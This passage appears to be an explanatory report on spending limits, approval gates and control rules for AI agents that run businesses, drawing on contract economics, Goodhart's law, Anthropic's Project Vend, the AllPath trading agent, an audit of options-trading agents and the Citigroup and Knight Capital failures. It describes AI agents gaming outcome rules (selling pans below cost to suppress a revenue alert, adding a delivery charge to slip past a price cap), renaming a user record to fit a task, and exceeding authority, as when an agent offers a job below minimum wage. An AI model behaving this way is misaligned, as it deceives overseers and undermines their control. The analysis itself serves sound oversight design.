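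Returning money to the pool creates a further risk if a payment's outcome is unclear. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget of two payments, one for each of two agents. The second agent makes its payment. The first agent sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the software assumes that the payment failed and returns the money to the pool. The second agent spends that money, and then the first agent's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget for two, although every step looked correct when the software took it.

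To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until the payment service confirms what happened. If the service never confirms, the budget loses that amount for good. For the kitchen firm, a lost message could make $3,000 unavailable over a weekend, even though the money never left the bank.

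## Can the rules be complete, and what if the agent works against them?

Suppose the kitchen firm runs short of shelf space, and its agent rents a storage unit for three years at $2,900 a month. The agent signs the lease online, and no money leaves the account that day. Rule 2 checks payments, so the gate doesn't hold the lease. Each month's rent also goes through because it is below $5,000. The firm has committed to paying $104,400, more than a week's revenue, without anyone's approval.

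A rule about leases would have caught this, but nobody thought to write one. Similar gaps will probably remain, because nobody can list every harmful action in advance. An agent that searches for the best result may also take harmful actions the rules don't cover more often than it would by chance.

### What the three rules leave open

The agent could also promise a customer a lifetime guarantee, make one supplier the firm's only source of pans, or send the customer list to an advertising company. It could enter 60 paid hours a week for a packer who works 40, which raises his pay by half without changing his hourly rate. None of these is a salary change or a payment above $5,000, and none would change this week's revenue much.

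Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that people can rarely write one, and that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. In one of their examples, someone agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

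People can't imagine everything that might happen, and whoever enforces a contract may be unable to verify the facts, as when a gate has no record to check. Writing terms also costs money, so even a foreseeable case may not be worth covering. Suppose the kitchen firm would have to spend $400 to write and test a rule for a mishap that would cost $50,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The rule would save $50 a year on average and take eight years to pay for itself, so the firm reasonably leaves it out. But if the firm leaves out rules for 200 such mishaps, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is 18%.

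Some gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people often leave terms open because they expect to know more later and to renegotiate then. The kitchen firm might let its agent handle returns for a month, with somebody watching, before setting a rule for them.

### Why a clerk would have asked about the lease

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example from earlier research on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward depends only on the boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over.

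A person whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed, and the paper treats these expectations as implied terms of her contract. Courts and customs supply what the written terms leave out. Similarly, a purchasing clerk with a $5,000 limit would know not to sign a three-year lease, even without a rule against it.

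The paper is mostly about systems trained on a numerical reward, where anything outside the reward has no value. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about broken vases and signed leases, so it starts with much of the background knowledge the robot lacked, but it is less certain whether it will use that knowledge at the right moment.

A catch-all rule doesn't replace this knowledge. Researchers have suggested penalising a robot for any large effect on its surroundings, which would protect the vase. But if the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine, nobody would care about the vase. At the kitchen firm, a ban on all unusual commitments would stop the agent from renting emergency storage on the night a pipe bursts in the warehouse.

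### Rules and standards

Lawmakers have the same choice between precise terms and general ones. "Drive no faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it.

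Rules therefore suit events that happen often. If a rule costs $400 to write and almost nothing to apply, and judging a case individually costs $20, the rule is cheaper after 20 cases. The kitchen firm's agent makes 300 changes and payments a week, so a rule on payments soon saves money. The firm signs a lease perhaps once in five years, so a standard such as "ask before you commit the firm to anything large" is cheaper for leases.

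A precise rule also produces errors in both directions. Rule 2 holds the warehouse's $6,000 monthly rent, even though that payment is always in order, and lets the storage lease through. Lawyers would call the rule overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from timing, since a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. The firm could fix both errors by exempting the rent and adding leases, but only because it now knows about them.

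The standard covers cases that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to apply it when they arise. If the agent applies it, the firm depends on the agent's judgment of what counts as large, and earlier tests showed how much models differ in when they ask a human.

### An agent that looks for the best result

In the lease example, the agent found a gap in the rules by accident while solving a storage problem. But an agent that looks for the highest profit treats a limit as one more fact about the problem, like the wholesale price of pans.

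Suppose the agent can raise prices by p percent, and the extra weekly profit in dollars is

profit(p) = 600p − 15p²

Higher prices earn more on each pan but drive customers away. Profit peaks at $6,000 a week with a 20% increase. The owner wants to keep her regular customers, so she sets a hard limit of 10%. Profit is still rising at that point, so the best permitted increase is 10%, which brings in $4,500. Economists call such a limit binding. A limit of 25% wouldn't bind, because the agent would stay at 20%.

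The slope of the profit curve at the limit measures the pressure on that limit. Here the slope is 600 − 30 × 10 = 300, so raising the limit by one percentage point would add about $300 a week in profit. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit.

Now let the agent also set a delivery charge, which no rule mentions, and suppose customers care only about the total they pay. If the charge is d percent of the price, the profit is

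600(p + d) − 15(p + d)²

The agent raises prices by 10%, adds a 10% delivery charge and earns the full $6,000. Every price is within the limit, but customers still pay 20% more.

If the rule held larger increases for approval instead of blocking them, the agent could propose 20% and wait for an answer. But if approval takes a week or the owner usually refuses, the agent would still do better to stay at 10% and add the charge.

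No language model agent solves these equations, and many just carry out the task they are given. The mathematical model fits an agent better the more it compares its options by their results, as the instruction "maximise profit" requires.

### Goodhart's law

A target also draws effort away from whatever it doesn't measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about workers with several tasks. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better paying a fixed salary, even though it could easily reward the scores.

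Suppose the kitchen firm gives its agent $2,000 a month to divide between advertising and sturdier packaging. Spending a dollars on advertising adds 100√a dollars to this month's profit. Spending q dollars on packaging saves 100√q dollars in breakages, but those savings appear next quarter. The best plan for the firm is to split the money equally:

| Plan | This month's profit | Later savings | Total |
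|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 on each | $3,162 | $3,162 | $6,325 |
| $2,000 on advertising | $4,472 | $0 | $4,472 |

If the firm judges the agent by this month's profit, the agent chooses the second plan. The figure on the director's screen then rises by 41%, while the firm's real gain falls by 29%.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Monthly profit is normally a fair measure of how a firm is doing, because most of what raises it is also good for the firm. An agent that selects actions by their effect on monthly profit will also find actions that raise it without being good for the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video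 game and rewarded for points. The boat circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

The firm could restore the better plan by reserving $1,000 for packaging. But it has to know that packaging matters, so this remedy covers only what the firm has listed as important.

### When the agent can move the figure

An agent can work against outcome rules more easily than action rules. Rule 1, an action rule, relies on payroll records that the agent can change only through the gate. Rule 3, an outcome rule, relies on weekly revenue, and influencing revenue is most of a pricing agent's job.

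Rule 3 alerts the managing director when weekly revenue falls below $72,000. Suppose that on Saturday, revenue for the week is on track to be $70,400. The agent has instructions to keep revenue up, so it cuts the price of a pan below cost. The extra sales bring in $3,000, but the firm bought those pans for $3,600. Revenue for the week comes to $73,400, so no alert goes out. The firm has lost $600 on the pans, and the director doesn't find out that sales were weak.

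Agents can also change a record to fit the task. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find the user it was looking for, so it renamed another user to match and carried on.

The director can make the measure harder for an agent to influence by watching gross profit after returns as well as revenue. Selling the pans below cost would have lowered gross profit. But profit after returns isn't known until weeks later, because customers need time to send things back. An agent can also influence it, for example by making returns difficult.

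### The nearest unblocked strategy

A natural response to the delivery charge is to limit it too. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people really want), explains why designers may never finish adding such limits. If they forbid the action a system ranks highest, the next highest may be the most similar action that the ban doesn't cover.

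In the article's example, an AI system has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it gains the option of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the system turns to cocaine. They add the other prohibited drugs, and it looks for a new one that isn't on the list. When they ban machines from forcing any drug on people, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to persuade the public with advertisements. After each patch, the system behaves well until it becomes capable enough to find the next option.

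Arbital gives conditions for this. The system must choose actions by their consequences, or search in some similar way. The situation must offer too many possibilities for anyone to describe every near equivalent of a forbidden action. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent. Business offers far more ways to achieve the same thing. In Anthropic's Project Vend, for example, refunds took the place of discounts. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways that nobody anticipated.

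People sometimes respond to bans this way too. Colombian law forbids public bodies from awarding contracts without competition during the four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that these awards fell by 95% during the ban, so nearly everyone obeyed it. But in the two weeks before it began, the awards were 209% higher than in ordinary years, and during the ban small purchases, which the law still allowed, rose by 18%. From eight weeks before the ban to ten weeks after the election, there were 26% fewer awards without competition than usual. That difference could be chance, so the ban may have done little more than change when contracts were awarded.

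Paul, a commenter on the Arbital article, accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much. He expects sensible developers to avoid any system that maximises a stated goal minus a list of exceptions, because that design "looks totally doomed" from the start. The article's author replies that advanced systems will probably maximise something over a large range of options, whatever their design. They don't settle the question, but both reject the design that a firm uses on a small scale when it tells its agent to maximise profit and adds three rules.

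### Clustering just below the limit

In the pricing model, the agent settles exactly at its limit. Public purchasing shows the same pattern on a large scale, because the law often requires more competition above a certain contract value. In Colombia, buyers themselves estimate the value that decides which procedure applies. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that 86% of purchases in the last 5% below the limit for the simplest procedure are there because of the limit. The share is 63% for the higher limit, the one for open tenders.

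The limits rise every January with the minimum wage, and the clusters move with them. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure on both sides of the higher limit, show no cluster there. In Chile, the government abolished a limit in 2024, and there was no cluster below it in 2025 or 2026.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that Czech contracts clustered just below newly introduced limits, mainly for construction and services and less for goods. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, also report that Czech construction contracts clustered after the limits changed in 2012 and 2016.

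The Colombian contracts clustered just below the tender limit look worse for the taxpayer. They attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for contracts just above it, and their final price was 4.6% below the estimate, compared with 8.7%. The limit may not have caused all of this, because buyers who keep a contract below it may otherwise differ from those who don't.

This evidence concerns officials with reasons of their own, such as saving time or favouring a supplier, so it doesn't show that an AI agent would do the same. But it does suggest an easy check on the kitchen firm's payments. If they are spread fairly evenly, about as many should fall between $4,750 and $5,000 as between $4,500 and $4,750. If the firm counts 18 in the upper band and 5 in the lower, chance alone would produce a surplus that large only about once in 190 times. There may be an innocent reason, such as a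 supplier who charges $4,990 for a pallet, but somebody should look at the 18 invoices.

### Incomplete rules still reduce losses

Incomplete rules can still be worthwhile if they prevent more harm than they cost. Whether they do depends on how much of the harm they block returns in another form. Suppose the agent would lose the firm $50,000 a year without rules, and the rules block $40,000 of that. If none of the blocked harm returns, the firm loses $10,000 a year. If half returns, it loses $30,000, and if all of it returns, it loses $50,000, the same as without rules.

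Mistakes don't come back this way. Once the gate stops the $7,400 payment, the misread digits don't lead to another attempt by a different route. Harm from an agent that pursues a target may return, as the delivery charge did. The reply is therefore convincing for a firm that worries mainly about errors. As agents become more capable, they will probably misread fewer invoices and see more alternatives to a blocked action. Rules would then prevent less harm by catching errors, and more of the remaining harm would be the kind that can return.

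### Limits on the worst case

A hard limit can cap a loss without anyone predicting how it would happen. If the firm gives its agent a separate bank account with $20,000 in it and no overdraft, the agent can't pay out more than $20,000 before somebody refills the account. That holds whatever the agent's reason for paying, even for a much more capable agent, as long as the agent can't refill the account or reach another one.

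A limit on each payment doesn't guarantee a maximum loss. With a limit of $5,000 a payment and 300 payments a week, the agent could spend $1.5 million a week. Only a limit on total spending caps the loss, and even with a weekly limit of $20,000, the agent could spend $80,000 if nobody checked for four weeks.

The cap limits only the losses it counts. The storage lease created a debt of $104,400 when the account held $20,000, and the account balance does not limit the damage from a leaked customer list. A more capable agent will usually get broader work, including negotiation and correspondence, so more of the harm it could do will fall outside the account.

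Tight limits also cost money. In the pricing model without a delivery charge, the 10% limit lowers the firm's profit by $1,500 a week. The owner may think her regular customers are worth that, but she should know the figure.

### Blocking whatever is not on a list

Under default-deny, the gate stops every action that isn't on a list of permitted ones, which is the reverse of the kitchen firm's present arrangement. Nobody has to foresee the lease, because signing contracts isn't on the list. Arbital recommends the same approach for advanced AI systems, which should choose among approved strategies rather than among all those that nobody has forbidden.

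In the economics of contracts, Grossman, Hart and Moore use "residual control" to mean the power to decide what a contract doesn't specify. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that act through a user's account, where the platform and the user may both want that power. In the kitchen firm, the gate's default determines who has it. If the gate allows whatever no rule mentions, the agent decides the cases nobody foresaw, whereas a person decides them under default-deny.

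A list of permitted tools restricts an agent only as much as the broadest tool on it allows. Kaptein and colleagues call such a list genuine enforcement, since an agent without an email tool can't send email. But suppose the firm lists "send email" so that the agent can answer suppliers. If a supplier offers a three-year deal and the agent replies "we accept", the firm may well have a contract. A tool that runs code is broader still, because the agent can use it to write a program that sends email, even if "send email" isn't on the list.

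Narrow tools work better. If a tool accepts only one of twelve suppliers, one of 200 products and a quantity up to 500, the agent can use it only to agree to an order, and the firm can examine everything the tool can do.

The list makes the agent less flexible. If a tenth of its 300 weekly actions fell outside the list, the finance manager would have 30 decisions a week on top of her current eight. The loss of flexibility is greater with a more capable agent, because firms pay for one so that it can do things nobody listed.

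### Reading a limit as a hint

The pricing model assumes that the agent treats a limit only as an obstacle. An agent that wants what its owner wants can also learn from the limit. A 10% limit on price increases suggests that the owner doesn't want customers to pay much more, so such an agent would leave the delivery charge unchanged or ask about it. It could also infer from "hold any payment above $5,000" that the finance manager wants to see large commitments, and send her the lease before signing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a similar idea: a system that is uncertain about its own goals may value human input because it can learn from that input what people want.

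This is the only reply that works for harms that no rule or list covers. More capable models should also be better at guessing what a limit is for, but they can still guess wrong. If the firm set the limit at $5,000 only because its bank charges a fee above that amount, an agent that took the limit as a sign of caution would send the finance manager unnecessary questions.

The larger difficulty is that this reply depends on the agent's intentions, while the gate was attractive because it did not depend on them. Reports that AI developers published in 2026 describe agents that exceeded their authorised scope in tests and, in some cases, on real systems. Asking many questions doesn't prove that an agent has good intentions, because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, a system could ask only where it expects people to agree and go ahead without asking where it expects them to disagree.

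A firm can easily make a rule's purpose clearer by writing the reason next to it, such as "hold any payment above $5,000, because the finance manager wants to see whatever commits us to a large expense". A cooperative agent can then apply that reason to a lease, which the payment rule doesn't cover. The software that holds payments can't enforce a reason, so it still needs the $5,000 limit.

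## What has happened when such limits were used in practice?

Companies rarely publish what their limits on an agent stopped and what got past them. Two of the more detailed accounts come from small experiments, one with a shop in an office lunchroom and the other with a trading agent that one person runs on a home computer. Regulators have documented two much larger failures, at Citigroup and Knight Capital. Both involved conventional trading software rather than AI agents, but the firms relied on the same kinds of limits and warnings.

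### An AI shopkeeper and its AI manager

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, had a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The agent, called Claudius, lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop expanded to New York and London and losing weeks became rare.

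The strictest limit was on buying. Claudius could look up prices on suppliers' websites but had no access to a payment system, so it had to go to a person for every purchase, which is an approval threshold of zero dollars. Anthropic doesn't report how often people refused a purchase, so it's unclear how many bad orders the limit prevented, if any.

Required procedures also helped. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes. No gate enforced it, so an instruction alone can evidently improve an agent's ordinary work.

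The third change was a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. In one message it announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

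Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On a $10 item, a 20% discount costs the shop $2 and a full refund costs it $10. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 such discounts and 10 refunds a month, which cost it $300. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, it would lose $340, so the manager would have made things worse. If it had started with only 2 refunds, its losses would have fallen from $220 to $100. Anthropic gives the proportions but not the amounts, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of the manager.

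The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes because Anthropic also switched to newer models, improved the instructions and showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. The employees were also getting tired of asking for deals.

### The onion contract

One employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead, and the manager proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The employee would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle any difference from the agreed price. The manager cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts.

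None of the shop's limits would have stopped the plan. The human check applied to purchases, but the shop wasn't going to buy any onions. A dollar threshold wouldn't have helped either, because the amount was only $260. The plan failed only because someone who knew about an obscure law read the conversation in time.

A rule could have covered another incident. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Again a colleague stepped in and told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone. The need for limits on wages and hiring is easy to foresee, and a gate on a hiring tool could enforce both. But Claudius made the offer in a chat message, which such a gate would not have checked.

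Many of the employees were deliberately trying to trick the agents, so an ordinary shop would get fewer requests of that kind. It would also have fewer people reading the agent's messages.

### A real shop with a lease

In 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) lists the shop's reported backing as $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices. It also hired two full-time workers, but according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Their basic protection therefore doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, which seems wise after the offer of $10 an hour.

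For most other decisions, the agent chooses when to involve a person. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Luna asks "the Board" when a tool is broken, a capability is missing or the strategy is unclear to it. This arrangement doesn't cover decisions where the agent is confident but wrong.

An AI agent running a shop ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Candles are a normal product for such a shop, so a list of permitted goods wouldn't have prevented the order, and a spending limit would have stopped it only if the order was large. A rule could compare each order with recent sales, but a new shop has few sales to compare with.

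In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said a tungsten cube cost $162 and was priced at $225, a margin of 28%. If that is right, it is a clear improvement on Claudius's early cube sales. But these figures come from the agent itself, and an owner would want to get them from the accounts instead.

### A trading agent that revises its own rules

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives a fuller record of what each limit did. The AllPath agent has traded since August 2026 in a paper account, which uses real market prices but no real money. It keeps each trading strategy in a file, with the reasons for holding a stock and rules such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". During market hours, an ordinary program checks these rules every 15 to 60 minutes. Depending on the strategy's settings, the program notifies Zhang, asks for approval or places the order itself.

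A gate limits the value of each order and the number of trades per day. Options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, have further limits. The value limits never apply to closing an options position, because closing reduces the risk and blocking it could trap the owner in a losing trade. The kitchen firm could make the same exception for cancelling an order with a supplier.

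Each night, the agent reviews the day and may propose changes to its own strategies. A second gate accepts a change only if it meets three conditions:

- The strategy file is identical to the version the agent worked from.
- The version number goes up.
- The change affects only the reasons and the trading rules.

The last condition prevents the agent from giving itself more authority or turning off the monitoring of a strategy.

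From 11 to 27 August, Zhang also had to approve every change from the nightly review. All six proposals had passed the gate, but Zhang approved four and rejected two. Both rejected proposals were to buy more of a chip stock after its price had gone up. Zhang believed that chip stocks move in cycles and that it was better to wait for the price to come back down. Nothing in the agent's proposals reflected that belief, and no check in the code could have applied it. Half of the decisions took more than 8.8 hours, and one took over three days because of a weekend.

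For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect as soon as they passed the gate, which rejected none of the 56. The system also had a drawdown breaker as a backstop. If the account fell more than a set percentage below its highest value, changes would again need approval until a person reset the breaker. The breaker, an outcome rule that would have brought back an action rule, never triggered.

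During those five weeks, the agent added 19 trading rules without approval. Zhang, who could still change strategies by talking to the agent, later removed 11 of them, typically about eight days after they were added. In the largest case, the agent added the same kind of exit rule to four strategies on 31 August, and Zhang removed it from all four on 8 September. The removals suggest that dropping the approval step postponed part of the review instead of making it unnecessary. They don't prove that the rules were bad, because, as Zhang points out, an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons. A poor rule can run for eight days in a paper account without losing real money, but in a live account, removing the rule would not undo the trades it had caused.

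Changes that came out of these conversations still needed approval. Zhang approved 53 of the 57 proposals and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The high approval rate is weak evidence that the agent's ideas were good, since many of them probably reflected what Zhang had just asked for.

### Strategies that nobody was watching

Every check missed the most serious fault. The monitoring program checks only strategies marked as active, but all four live strategies were still marked as drafts, so for days their stop-losses, the rules that sell a stock after a large fall, were not in force. Every screen showed the strategies as normal, and Zhang found the problem by hand. The system now labels such strategies "not monitored" wherever they appear.

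In another incident, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although no trades existed, and used up five rules that could each trigger only once. Zhang noticed this while reading the trading journal. AllPath now treats a missing order number as an error.

The agent found one fault itself, in its first nightly proposal. A strategy for the chipmaker Nvidia was supposed to stop buying once the stock made up 12% of the account. The rule said "position weight below 12", but the strategy gave its target weight as a decimal, with 20% written as 0.2, so the weight was always below 12 and the limit had no effect. The agent proposed the correct units, and Zhang approved the change. A person could easily miss this fault because "below 12" looks sensible.

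### What zero rejections can mean

A gate might never reject anything for several reasons, including that it is unnecessary. In AllPath, the main reason is that the gate tests whether a change fits the current file and stays within the agent's authority, not whether the trading is good. The two proposals that Zhang rejected met both conditions, so such a gate would have let through any number of similar ones.

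Violations may also be too rare to appear in 56 changes. If one change in 1,000 broke the conditions, there would still be a 95% chance of seeing none. The condition about authority takes almost no effort to check, so it could be worth keeping even if there is only one attempt to break it in several years.

The count may leave out some violations. AllPath checks a proposal for most of the same faults when the agent submits it, before the gate checks it again. If the agent has to correct a draft at that point, the later statistics include only the corrected version.

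The last possibility is that the limit doesn't work. The Nvidia limit would never have rejected anything, and neither would a stop-loss that isn't in force. A well-behaved agent also produces zero rejections, so the count alone can't show whether the limit works.

A firm can test whether a limit works by deliberately sending a forbidden request. The kitchen firm could have its agent's payment tool request $6,000 for a test supplier once a month and check that the gate holds it. It should also record how often the gate runs and how close the accepted payments come to the limit. If the largest payment of the year was $1,200, there was nothing for the $5,000 limit to stop. But something is broken if the bank statement lists twelve payments above $5,000 and the gate held none.

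AllPath has one operator, who is also the paper's first author, and the market changed between the two periods, so Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer. But the paper shows that both kinds of oversight can miss a fault that someone notices by looking at the relevant screen.

### How common are such limits?

AllPath's developer thought carefully about limits, but other developers may not. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined what safeguards exist in agents that trade options. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub, found 765 projects and judged 215 relevant. Most of the 215 were new and little used. Developers had created 129 of them in the two weeks around one programming contest, and 161 had no "stars", the site's marks of approval.

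The choice of limit is especially important for options. Someone who sells a call option receives a fee and promises to sell 100 shares at a fixed price if the buyer asks for them. Suppose an agent collects $200 for promising shares at $100 each, without owning any. If the price rises to $150, the agent has to buy the shares for $15,000 and sell them for $10,000, losing $4,800 after the fee. At $300 a share, it loses $19,800, and the possible loss has no upper limit. A gate that compares the $200 fee with a $5,000 threshold would let this order through.

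Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems in detail, and 22 of them can place orders. They counted a limit only if something outside the model enforces it:

| Group | Can place orders | Limit outside the model | No mandatory human step | Unlimited loss possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces for agents | 8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Open-source projects with 20 or more stars | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Less popular projects, chosen for their designs | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
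| Total | 22 | 10 | 17 | 13 |

The total of 10 out of 22 overstates how common these limits are, because the researchers picked the third group to cover designs that the others lacked. In the first two groups, which include every system of their kind that the researchers found, only 4 of 15 have a limit outside the model. The two projects with the most safeguards had zero and three stars.

A limit on order size also doesn't solve the problem with options. Of the 13 systems that can run up an unlimited loss, 4 have such a limit. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the largest possible loss before each order and rejecting the order if that loss is unlimited or too high. Four of the 22 systems already calculate and enforce a maximum loss.

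Some brokers' safeguards have gaps. Webull's interface contains code that limits the value and quantity of an order, but the part that checks options orders doesn't use that code. tastytrade requires a confirmation code from a trial run before an order, but the agent can request and use the code without a person. IBKR and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, but the customer can still approve one with no limit on its loss.

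The audit assessed the systems' documented designs. One person scored the first systems, and a language model helped score the 13 added later. The audit counted a safeguard as missing if a company used it but hadn't documented it, and as present even if a user had turned it off. The results therefore show what these systems allow, but not how often an agent has lost money this way.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

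Regulators' investigations of conventional trading firms give a more complete record of real losses. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks.

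FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's financial conduct regulator, follows the order through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's mistaken order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The next system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| A trading program started to sell | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
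| Citigroup actually sold | | $1.4 billion |

The hard limits were $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock. They stopped more than half of the order by value, but 291 stocks, worth $196 billion in total, were each below both limits. The firm had no hard limit on the total for this trading desk, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order.

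The New York limit was $4 billion, about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, and the mistaken order was more than 100 times the limit. A limit can therefore catch typing errors of this size without careful statistics, as long as it covers the right total. A firm that pays suppliers in batches could apply the same lesson by holding the whole batch when one payment exceeds a limit, since an error in one line may affect the others.

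For the remaining stocks, the firm relied on warnings. The trader got a single window with 711 lines, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's banking supervisor, reports that 65 lines concerned hard limits. The rest concerned soft limits, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The next window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

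A missing data feed had made the mistake harder to see. Normally, one field on the screen showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Without the feed, the system used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which resembled the 58 million the trader had expected. The order had also triggered a soft limit of $100 million on the total, but that warning was at the bottom of the 711 lines and showed only that the system couldn't find the value. If the software had blocked orders without a price, the order would have gone no further.

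The people who were supposed to monitor the sale didn't stop it either. The usual team was on leave, and the desk that covered for it didn't pass on the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff at that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the sale ended, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

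The trader discovered the mistake while checking another system, which tracks the desk's overall risk, to see that a colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in one direction, but it showed $800 million in the other, and that figure was growing fast. The trader managed to cancel the order three minutes later, at 09:10, 14 minutes after sending it. A major European share index had fallen by just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

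One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than a set percentage after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and nobody had reviewed it since. The control suspended only 8 stocks on the day, and the FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more. Within two weeks, Citigroup returned the threshold to 5%, reduced the hard limit per stock to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on the total.

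### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US brokerage Knight Capital had even less protection ten years earlier. In July 2012, a technician installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The old program on the eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched that function on. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders for customers' trades and didn't stop when the trades were complete, because Knight had moved the code that counted them.

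According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders to Knight Capital turned into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees with the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the old function. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC said the emails gave Knight an opportunity to find and fix the fault. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, they contained no instructions about what to do, and employees generally didn't read messages of this type when they arrived.

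Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where many of the unwanted positions collected, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight built up an average of more than $2 million of positions every second that morning, so an alert to a person would have come too late to keep the account near its limit.

Knight's main monitoring tool didn't send alerts. It displayed positions but not their limits, so whoever was watching had to remember the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior employees saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed positions from several sources. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and it stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the fault.

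Like Citigroup, Knight already used the right kind of limit elsewhere in the firm. One of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when their profit or loss went outside a set range. Another control limited the price of an order, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did.

### What stopped the loss?

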